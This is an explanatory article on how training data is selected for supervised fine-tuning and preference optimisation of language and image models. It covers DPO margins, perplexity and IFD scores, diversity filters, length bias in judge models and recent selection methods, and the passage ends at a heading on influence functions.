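# Data selection for fine-tuning and preference learning in generative models

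## What does selecting training data involve?

Data selection means choosing which of the available examples to train a model on. It matters a good deal in the later stages of building a language model or an image generator, when developers further train a model that has already learned from a very large body of text or images, using a smaller, more carefully chosen set. The set contains examples of good outputs, or pairs of outputs in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. Public collections of this kind are large and uneven. Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI language model, has 52,000 items, and the similar Evol set has 196,000.

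Developers select training data to improve performance, reduce training costs and remove undesirable behaviour such as toxicity, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). A stronger claim is that a small, well-chosen part of the data can train a better model than the whole. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, reported this result using a tenth of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. But Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested popular methods for choosing instruction data and found that they often failed to beat random selection. To weigh such results, a reader needs to know something about how training uses each example and what the researchers compared their subset with.

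### Learning from examples and from pairs

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to any output y given a prompt x. It predicts the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities. This product is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of example outputs given their prompts. The model learns to imitate these outputs, but a single example doesn't show what a worse answer would look like.

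A preference pair supplies that contrast. It consists of a prompt and two outputs, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Learning from such labels requires some account of how they arise, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r(x, y) and sets the probability that output y₁ beats output y₂ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

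where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Labels are therefore noisy by assumption, and noisiest where the two outputs are close.

A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred ("winning") output and y_l is the rejected ("losing") one, so training pushes the preferred output's score above the rejected output's. The difference between the two scores is the external margin of the pair. In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model and then train the language model to produce outputs with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

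Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the classical objective has a known solution. The ideal model π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(r/β) and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

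Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the model itself, as β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, which is very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one output from that of the other. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training in place of π*, yields the DPO loss:

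$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \quad \text{where } \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained, with parameters θ. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, normally of the model after supervised fine-tuning. Δ_w is the preferred output's log-probability under π_θ minus its log-probability under π_ref, and Δ_l is the same difference for the rejected output. 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, 𝔼 is an average over them, and log is the natural logarithm. The positive number β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

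The implicit margin is the difference Δ_w − Δ_l. It measures how much more the preferred output's log-probability has risen from the reference than the rejected output's. Deng and colleagues calculate it without the factor β, which Rafailov and colleagues include in their implicit reward. For a fixed β, including the factor does not change how pairs rank, but it rescales the margins, making them ten times smaller at β = 0.1.

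### One pair worked through

Suppose that after some training on a single pair, the preferred response's log-probability is 5 above its value under the reference model, and the rejected response's is 5 below. The implicit margin is 5 − (−5) = 10. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 1, so the loss is −log σ(1), about 0.313.

The gradient of the loss, which determines the update to the parameters, raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size depends on a weight, σ(−β × margin), which is here σ(−1), or about 0.269. The same arithmetic for a pair on which the model has not moved, and for one that it orders the wrong way round, gives:

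| Implicit margin | Margin × β | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −10 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

So DPO already gives the wrongly ordered pair 2.7 times the weight of the correctly ordered one, before anyone selects any data. The extra weight helps if the label is right and the model has something to learn, but it does harm if the annotator made a mistake. The margin alone does not distinguish these cases, which is one reason researchers disagree over whether to keep pairs with large or small margins, the question in the title of *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025).

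At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair in the pool has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693, as in the middle row. Implicit margins therefore cannot rank the pairs until a model has been trained. Deng and colleagues train a small model on a random sample of the pairs, then use it to score the whole pool. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the preferred output's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 15, the margin would still be 10 and the loss still 0.313, although the model would be less likely to produce the preferred answer than before training.

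### Image generators

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, and they do not readily provide a log-probability for an output. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, train them by mixing a clean image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε to get x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. As the step t runs from 1 to 1,000, ᾱ_t shrinks and the image fades until almost only noise remains. A network predicts the noise from the mixture, the step and, in text-to-image models, the prompt. The denoising error is the gap between the true noise and this prediction, and the training loss is its squared size, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². An image's denoising error varies with the step and the noise drawn. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that recent text-to-image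 models increasingly use a related method called flow matching. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, described in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), is one of these. It works on a compressed version of the image and predicts a velocity, the direction of travel between noise and image, so the corresponding error is the gap between the true and predicted velocity. The diffusion form of DPO uses changes in denoising error where the text version uses changes in log-probability.

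### Pool, budget and subset

Selecting training data means scoring the examples in a pool, setting a budget, and keeping a subset that fits it. Albalak and colleagues divide this into a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to determine whether the example is kept. The utility function can be as simple as assigning 1 to a text of more than ten tokens and 0 to any other. The mechanism can keep the highest-scoring examples, keep those that pass a threshold, or sample at random with higher-scoring examples more likely to be chosen.

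*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) defines the ideal version of the problem as finding the subset of at most K examples that gives the best test performance after training. Testing every subset is infeasible, since there are 17 trillion ways to choose ten examples from a hundred and each subset would need its own training run. The usual shortcut is to score each example separately and take the K with the highest scores. Yin and Rush name the assumptions behind this shortcut, including that adding an example never lowers performance and helps less as the subset grows.

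That assumption is hard to reconcile with the claim that a subset can beat the full pool, because if extra examples never hurt, the full pool must be at least as good as any part of it. A subset can do better only if some examples do harm, for instance because their labels are wrong, or if the training settings suit a smaller set better. Another weakness of scoring examples separately is that two near-copies of a good example both score highly, though the second adds little. Many methods therefore also aim for diversity, meaning that the selected examples cover a range of topics, tasks or styles.

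The compute needed for scoring grows with the size of the pool, not the number of examples selected, because rejected examples need scores too. Yin and Rush estimate that matching words takes almost no compute. A score based on how improbable the text is under a model takes one pass through that model per example, and a score based on gradients takes the equivalent of about three passes, roughly as much compute as training on the example. The selector model, which scores the examples, is therefore often smaller than the target model, which trains on the selected ones. In their experiments, with target models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the target had to be about five times the selector's size before improbability scores made the best use of compute, and about ten times for gradient scores. Using a smaller selector works only if small and large models rank the examples similarly. Deng and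 colleagues found a strong correlation between the implicit margins from Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, which is encouraging, although the two sizes are not far apart.

### Neighbouring methods

Several other techniques improve a preference dataset without selecting from it. Reweighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. Ada-DPO, a variant covered in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), gives clear preferences larger weights and ambiguous ones smaller weights. A weight of zero amounts to removal, so reweighting is close to selection, but it saves no compute while every pair still passes through the model. Ordering by difficulty changes only the sequence of the pairs. Curri-DPO, for example, starts with pairs whose rewards differ widely and moves on to closer ones. Relabelling keeps the pair but changes its label. PerpCorrect,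 for instance, uses a separate language model to find and correct labels that look wrong.

Generating new data enlarges or replaces the pool. One variant of UltraFeedback discards the original outputs, samples five new answers per prompt from the model to be trained, and pairs the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest. By contrast, fDPO performs selection in the strict sense, dropping a pair when the model's own answer earns a higher reward than the preferred answer in the dataset. Published methods often combine these operations. For example, β-DPO filters pairs and also adjusts β for each batch. An improvement from such a combination does not by itself show that the filtering helped.

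### Before or after the labels

Pairs can also be selected before anyone has labelled them. Generating another answer is cheap, but a human judgement is expensive. Ten answers to one prompt form 45 possible pairs, and the budget limits how many of them annotators will see. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose the pairs whose labels should improve the final model most. Selecting pairs after labelling, as Deng and colleagues do, saves training compute and may remove errors, but it does not reduce annotation.

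The scores a method can use depend on whether the pairs have been labelled. Before labelling, a method can calculate how far apart a model scores two answers, but not whether the annotator will agree with the model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of active preference learning that first picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, then picks the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margin. A method can identify negative margins, where the label conflicts with the model's preference, only after labelling.

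### Two controls

Testing a selection method requires comparing a model trained on the selected data with one trained on the full pool and one trained on a random subset of the same size. The first comparison shows whether selection improves or worsens performance overall, and the second shows whether the method's scores contributed to the result. In the experiments of *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), performance levelled off by the time models had half of the data, for most methods and for random selection. If a method matches the full pool's performance with half of the examples, the reason may therefore be only that the pool was redundant.

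Some papers report results as a percentage of full-data performance, so 100 means the subset matches the full dataset. *Data-DPO* (2026), which selects training data for models that read both images and text, does this at budgets of 5, 10 and 15% and includes random selection among its baselines. Interpreting a score above 100 requires knowing how the full-data model was trained, because a subset that beats an untuned run may owe part of its lead to that run's settings. Diddee and Ippolito, for example, state that they did not tune the settings of their full-data runs for each dataset.

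Comparing a selection method with random selection takes more than one random draw, because results vary between draws. Diddee and Ippolito use three. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) uses five, and most of the methods it tests score within the range of those five. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for harmlessness on randomly chosen pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed and others did not. Active selection avoided these collapses, but the gap between active and random selection was far smaller with stronger models. Overall, active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long to run. They tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

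### Reading win rates

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so researchers commonly use another language model to judge the answers. AlpacaEval, the most common benchmark in this field, has 805 prompts. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer each prompt, and a judge model gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means the two models are on par. A win rate means little unless the baseline is named, because 55% against GPT-4 Turbo is a different achievement from 55% against a model trained on a random subset. Win rates are also subject to chance, and with 805 prompts the standard error can be as large as 1.8 percentage points.

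Judge models are also biased by the position and length of answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such models, found that on average they favour whichever answer comes first. Where human annotators saw a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of cases. AlpacaEval randomises the order of answers, which addresses position bias but not length bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much length can affect win rates by comparing a version of GPT-4 with itself. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Length bias is a serious confounder for data selection, since a subset rich in long answers can teach a model to write at length and so raise its win rate without making its answers better.

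Their length-controlled win rate corrects for differences in answer length. It uses a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length difference to zero then estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers. In the GPT-4 example, the range shrank to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

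The correction for length is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23 to 29% just by asking for different lengths, so a lead of a few points may still be partly due to length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that the estimate can fail when a model writes only long answers, because the regression has no short ones from which to estimate the effect of length. Adjusting for length also doesn't help when the judge wrongly rewards something else. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model as both labeller and judge, they saw win rates above 90% from models whose accuracy on standard benchmarks had dropped by more than 10 points.

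## What do the criteria for choosing instruction data measure?

Researchers score examples for supervised fine-tuning by how good the response is, how hard the example is for the model, how much the example differs from the others, how likely the target model already was to write the response, or how long the response is. Each score is a proxy for how much the model would improve by training on the example, but some examples that score highly on each one teach little or do harm. Most of the experiments below select from Alpaca and train Llama models from 2023 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so they are better evidence of which examples the scores favor than of how much a current model would gain.

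### Quality

Much of the interest in small datasets goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples they had assembled by hand. They took 750 from community websites, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Human annotators compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on all of Alpaca, and in 43% of cases they rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style and format of its answers. If that is right, a small set of consistent, well-written responses should be enough.

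The comparison with Alpaca changes both the source and the amount of data, so it is weak evidence about selecting from a given pool. The same paper tests selection more directly with 2,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with and without filters. ChatGPT rated the answers of the model trained on filtered data about half a point higher on a six-point scale. The filters relied on users' votes, but they also removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters and answers in the first person, so the half-point difference combines the effects of quality, length and style.

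*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT instead of a human curator to select data. ChatGPT was given every instruction and response in Alpaca and rated the response's accuracy from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 examples (18% of the pool) that scored at least 4.5. Training a 7-billion-parameter model then took 14 minutes instead of 80. GPT-4 rated the resulting models higher than both those trained on the full pool and those trained on 9,000 random examples. When people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, the model trained on the selected data won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times.

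The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were less favourable. The smaller model scored 38.8 with the selected data, 36.9 with random data and 40.9 with the full pool. Selecting examples by ChatGPT's ratings worked better than selecting them at random, but leaving out the lower-rated examples reduced the score.

This kind of scoring requires running a strong model over the whole pool, and it catches only the errors that model can detect. Chen and colleagues note that strong models write eloquent wrong answers that even people find hard to spot. The filter also removed a larger share of the coding examples (88%, leaving 85 of 718) than of all examples (82%), and the researchers blame this for their model's weak coding. OpenAI built both ChatGPT, which rated the data, and GPT-4, which judged the results, so the two may share biases that have little to do with accuracy.

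### Difficulty

Other scores do without a judge's opinion and use a model's own loss. For a response A of N tokens to an instruction Q, the mean loss is

$$L(A \mid Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

and perplexity is e raised to this number. A mean loss of 2 is a perplexity of 7.4, which means that the model gave a typical token a probability of 1/7.4, or about 14%. The calculation takes one pass through the model per example. It seems natural to train on the responses with the highest perplexity, since these are the ones the model has yet to learn.

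Choosing the examples with the highest loss works badly in practice. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on the highest-loss examples in Alpaca, and these performed much worse than the original Alpaca model. Developers want examples whose loss is high because the model is bad at following that kind of instruction. But loss can also be high because the response is garbled or wrong, or because the instruction allows thousands of good answers.

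Li and colleagues' remedy is to compare the loss with what it would be if the model saw the response alone. Their instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, is the ratio

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}.$$

The ratio's denominator is the model's loss on the same response without the instruction. Rare words are hard to predict with or without the instruction, so dividing by this loss partly cancels their effect. The ratio is low when the instruction greatly helps the model predict the response, and near 1 when it hardly helps. Li and colleagues treat examples with ratios near 1 as difficult and select those with the highest ratios below 1.

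Suppose the pool contains two responses to the question "Why is the sky blue?", with these invented losses:

| Response | Loss without the question | Loss with the question | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air scatters blue light more than red | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| The sky reflects the colour of the sea | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.90 |

The question makes the correct explanation much more likely, because the pretraining data contained many such explanations, but it makes the false one only slightly more likely. The false explanation therefore has the higher ratio, and a rule that keeps the highest ratios will select it first. If the response were a pancake recipe, the question might raise the loss, say from 2.0 to 2.1, for a ratio of 1.05. Li and colleagues discard everything above 1 on the grounds that the instruction and response do not belong together. This removes the recipe but keeps the false explanation.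 A ratio just below 1 may mean that the model has something to learn from the response, or that the response is wrong and the model correctly gave it a low probability.

Researchers still use the ratio in nearly this form. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) computes it with Qwen3.5-4B, discards examples with ratios of 1 or more, and keeps the top tenth of the rest, about 1.75 million examples. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) applies the same cut-off to training data for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Verilog code can be tested, so the paper applies the cut-off only after checking that the code functions correctly, which deals with the false-answer problem.

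To get the scores, Li and colleagues first trained the base model briefly on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters, to give it a basic ability to follow instructions. They then ran it twice on each example, once with the instruction and once without. According to human judges, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the original Alpaca model on 49 of 100 prompts and lost on 26. Models trained on random subsets of 5, 10 and 15% all did worse than the original. Training on the examples with the lowest ratios gave the worst results, so the ranking is informative. But the 5% model's MMLU score fell from 41.7 to 36.5, a larger drop than AlpaGasus showed. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had no such loss.

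The most common requests in the top 5% of examples by this ratio were to write or generate a story, generate a list, and explain a concept. In the bottom 5%, they were to rewrite, edit or change a sentence. Li and colleagues interpret this as a preference for creativity and deep understanding. Another explanation is that an edited sentence repeats most of the words in the instruction, which makes those words almost certain once the instruction is given, whereas the words of a story can't be predicted from a short instruction. The ratio may be measuring how open-ended a task is, and open-ended tasks aren't necessarily hard.

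### A small model as scorer

*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, could score instruction data for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-2 needed no preliminary training and scored the Alpaca dataset in 8 minutes, compared with 161 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model and 120 minutes for ratings from ChatGPT.

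One version of IFD divides perplexities instead of losses. A ratio of perplexities depends on the difference between the two losses, so it can rank examples differently from a ratio of losses. If the instruction lowers one response's loss from 0.4 to 0.2 and another's from 3.0 to 2.4, the loss ratios are 0.50 and 0.80. The perplexity ratios are e^(−0.2) = 0.82 and e^(−0.6) = 0.55, which reverses the order. Both ratios exceed 1 only when the instruction raises the loss, so the cut-off for mismatched examples is the same.

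The rank correlation between GPT-2's scores and those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was 0.68 on Alpaca and about 0.8 on two other pools. But selection depends on the top of the ranking, where the scores agreed much less. Only 28% of the examples in one model's top 5% of Alpaca were also in the other's, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

The difference showed up in the trained models. *Superfiltering* and several later papers report a winning score, which is wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts, plus 1. A score of 1 means parity with the model trained on the full pool, and 1.13 means that wins exceed losses by 13% of the prompts. Training on 5% of Alpaca gave a score of 1.13 when GPT-2 was used to select the data, 1.30 when the Llama model itself was used, and 0.94 when the data was chosen at random. GPT-2 thus kept part of the advantage over random selection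 in a twentieth of the time. On a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4, human judges gave the 5% model 49 wins, 46 losses and 5 ties against the full-data model. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger scorer does better because it is the same model that they then train. If so, IFD partly measures what a particular model lacks.

### Diversity

To keep near-copies out of a subset, researchers turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts lie close together. They usually measure the distance between two embeddings as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so the distance is 0 when both point the same way.

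One way to use embeddings is to divide the pool into clusters and draw some examples from each. Another is to build the subset one example at a time, adding whichever is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. A third is DEITA, from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), which selects for complexity, quality and diversity. DEITA goes down a list sorted by score and adds an example only if it is not too close to anything already in the subset. Say the subset contains "Give three tips for staying healthy". "List three ways to stay healthy" might lie at a distance of 0.05 and a request to debug a program at 0.7. With a minimum distance of 0.1, the filter would skip the paraphrase, however well it scored, and add the programming request. The paper reports that its models matched or beat the best open models of the time, which had trained on ten times as many examples.

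Embedding takes about one pass per example. The step-by-step method also compares each new choice with the rest of the pool, so picking 2,600 examples from Alpaca requires roughly 135 million comparisons, though each one takes little compute. A greater problem is that distance doesn't indicate value. Garbled text, a stray fragment of code or an instruction in the wrong language can all lie far from everything else, and a rule that selects for distance will pick them.

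Clustering alone did no better than random selection in *Superfiltering*. Subsets of Alpaca drawn evenly from clusters scored 0.93, 0.98 and 0.98 with 5, 10 and 15% of the data, while random subsets scored 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98. This is not very surprising, because a random sample of a few thousand examples already spreads over the pool's topics. Diversity matters more when examples are also chosen by a score that favours one kind of task, as IFD favours stories. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange answers was better than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" prompts, but they acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways.

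### Fit to the target model

Fit is the mean log-probability of a response under the target model, which is the mean loss with its sign reversed. Selecting for fit is therefore the opposite of selecting for high perplexity. The argument for it is that a model should more easily learn to imitate a response close to what it would have generated, and the poor results of high-perplexity data give this some support. A smaller model is a doubtful substitute for scoring fit, because the aim is to match the target model.

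However, if we select only the examples that the model already finds most predictable, it will learn almost nothing from them. In supervised fine-tuning, a training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The increase is therefore 50 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. Both very high and very low perplexity are thus suspect, and the Thai–English translation project draws the examples for its preliminary training from a middle band.

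Fit also depends on features of a response that are unrelated to its suitability. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined methods that choose worked solutions to reasoning problems by their log-probability. With Qwen3-4B-Base as the target model and solutions from four other models, the selected solutions averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones 15,400. However, mean log-probability rose with total length. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the length of the individual reasoning steps, which affected the score more than total length did. A developer using this score to find solutions suited to the model would therefore be selecting partly for how the text is divided into steps.

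### Response length

Response length is the criterion that takes the least compute, because measuring it requires no model. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, sorted Alpaca by response length and kept the 1,000 longest examples. With GPT-4 as judge, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on these beat models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples ChatGPT had rated highest, and on LIMA's hand-picked examples. Against the LIMA model, it won 46% of the comparisons and lost 28%. ChatGPT had rated most of the 1,000 longest examples only 3.5, well below AlpaGasus's threshold of 4.5. Either ChatGPT's ratings failed to capture something valuable in long responses, or GPT-4's judgments were biased toward length.

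Zhao and colleagues argue for the first explanation. Their model's answers were about as long as those of the model trained on LIMA, yet it won more often, so length cannot explain that result. This argument does not apply to the models trained on the full pool and on ChatGPT's choices, which wrote shorter answers. But in 425 comparisons with the full-pool model, people told to ignore length preferred the model trained on long examples 71% of the time.

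*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) examined GPT-4's judgements of 50 pairs of answers. In 33 pairs, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 preferred one for its detail. A human annotator agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. When the researchers told GPT-4 to ignore length and removed detail from its list of criteria, 94% of its verdicts matched the earlier ones. This could mean that the verdicts did not depend on length, or that GPT-4 did not follow the new instruction.

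*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) counted the distinct features that each Alpaca text activates inside a language model, and found a correlation of 0.92 between this count and the text's length. According to the paper, long responses might be good training data because they contain more to learn. That may be true, but a longer text also has more chances to activate any given feature, regardless of the text's quality.

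All the other criteria may be tracking response length. For IFD, suppose an instruction lowers the total loss on a response by 60, and that the response has a mean loss of 2 per token without it. For a response of 50 tokens, the total falls from 100 to 40, a ratio of 0.40. For one of 500 tokens, it falls from 1,000 to 940, a ratio of 0.94. With or without the instruction, the model predicts later words in a response mostly from the earlier ones. Other things being equal, long responses will therefore have ratios closer to 1 and a better chance of selection.

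Direct comparisons suggest that subsets chosen by other criteria overlap heavily with the longest responses but are not identical to them. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (2024) presents ITERIT, which selects examples by complexity and diversity and revises its choices during training. About 50% of all the examples in either ITERIT's selection or the set of longest responses were in both. If the two sets are equal in size, they share two-thirds of their members. ITERIT's selection had shorter responses on average but trained better models, so the third of its examples that differed seems to have affected the results.

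Comparing a method's chosen subset with a random subset of matching length can help address the question. *MADS* (2026), which scores examples using activations inside the model, built such a random subset. It also used a regression to separate the effects of score and length on which examples were selected, and found that the score's effect was 1.9 times that of length. But both tests consider only the length of the instruction, so they don't show whether the method favours long responses, which is where the judge's bias would matter.

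With reasoning data, the criteria can conflict. *Select2Reason* (2025) compared the longest, middle and shortest reasoning traces when selecting 2, 5 and 10% of the data, and recommends choosing the longest as an effective rule that takes little compute. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, selection by fit favored the shorter solutions.

### Two recent methods

*D3* (2025) combines scores for diversity, difficulty and dependability. Diversity is an example's distance to the nearest one already chosen. For dependability, a judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, outputs 1 if the response is fluent, accurate and clear, and 0 otherwise. The dependability score is the probability of 1 relative to 0, so the judge needs to generate only one token per example.

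The difficulty score tries to solve the problem that defeated perplexity, namely that a token may be improbable only because many others would have done as well. For each token it takes the loss ℓ and the entropy H of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and calculates

$$\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\ell/\alpha}} - 1\right)\cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{H}{(\log V)^{\beta}},\, 0\right),$$

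where V is the size of the vocabulary and α and β are constants. The example's score is the average over its tokens. With both constants at 1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, a token with a loss of 3 scores 0.86 if the entropy is 0.5 and 0.47 if it is 5. The first is a case where the model was confident of a different token, the second one where it had no strong expectation. Training should concentrate on the confident mistakes, according to *D3*. However, a model that is confidently right about a faulty response produces the same numbers, which is why the method needs the dependability score as well.

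*D3* tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a budget of 5% of each of three pools: Alpaca, its GPT-4 version and WizardLM, which has 70,000 examples. Every selection method started from the same model, which had already trained on a random 1% of the pool. The winning scores against the full pool, over 1,030 prompts with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as judge, were:

| Pool | Highest perplexity | Random | IFD | D3 |
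|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4 responses | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| WizardLM | 0.48 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

D3 beat the full pool on all three, and its lead was largest on Alpaca, which has the most bad examples to remove. Random selection came within 3 to 11 points of parity with a twentieth of the data, so by this measure it provides most of the full pool's benefit without any scoring. Removing the difficulty score from D3 cut its result on Alpaca from 1.27 to 1.08, and removing dependability cut it to 1.12. Removing diversity cut it to 0.38, far below random selection, apparently because the hardest and most dependable examples are so similar that a model trained on them alone does badly elsewhere.

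The same paper also tests D3 on data from Alibaba's Taobao Live, where sellers present products on video. The task was to write their sales scripts. With 10% of about 65,000 examples and Qwen2.5-7B as the target model, D3 scored 1.11 overall, random selection 0.93 and IFD 0.71. IFD had beaten random selection on three general-purpose pools but did clearly worse than it on this specialised one. None of these experiments included selecting the longest responses as a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of D3's advantage that method would have matched.

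In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) measure an item's importance by how little a similar example in the prompt helps the model with it. For each item in the pool, an embedding model finds the most similar other item. The score is the target model's loss on the response with that similar item in the prompt as a demonstration, minus its loss without it. If the demonstration lowers the loss, the score is negative and the model can already handle the task with a hint. If the demonstration doesn't help or raises the loss, the score is high and the researchers consider the item worth training on. The method requires no preliminary training, and scoring Alpaca took 85 minutes.

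A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on a selected 1% of Alpaca, or 520 examples, had a winning score of 1.13 against the same model trained on the full pool. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 1.06. With 5% of the data, the scores were 1.21 and 1.16. In a parallel test with the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, random subsets of 1 to 15% all did worse than the full pool. The gains from selection were much smaller on a collection of tasks with reference answers, where 10% of the data fell short of the full pool in all three experiments and it took 30% to beat it consistently.

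Jiang and colleagues print five examples from the bottom of the ranking, with the responses "2", "Yes", "True", "Fact" and "Basketball". One demonstration is enough to show the model that the answer should be a single word, and when the whole response is one word, the mean loss can drop sharply. Knowing the format would make little difference to the mean over a paragraph. So this score, too, is likely to favour long responses because the loss is averaged. One of the five examples from the top 5% asks for the removal of every string containing the letter "a" from a list of apple, banana, orange and grape. All four contain it, but the response given in the data removes only apple. The model's "weakness" on this item may only reflect the low probability it assigns to a wrong answer.

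Each criterion suits some pools and tasks better than others, so a newer approach is to choose the criteria for each pool and task. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) describes DataMaster, an AI agent that reads a developer's plain-language request, inspects the pool and works out a selection strategy. Model fees average less than $5 per task. Models trained on its 10,000-example subsets outperformed those trained on the full pool in 12 of 18 single-domain settings.

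## How can an example's effect on the trained model be estimated?

Criteria such as length and difficulty describe an example but don't show what training on it would do. The direct test is to train the model with and without the example, then compare the losses on a validation set, a sample of the data on which the model should do well. This method is called leave-one-out retraining. Testing every example in a pool of 50,000 takes 50,001 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a technique from robust statistics to estimate the difference in loss with only one trained model.

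### From retraining to a dot product

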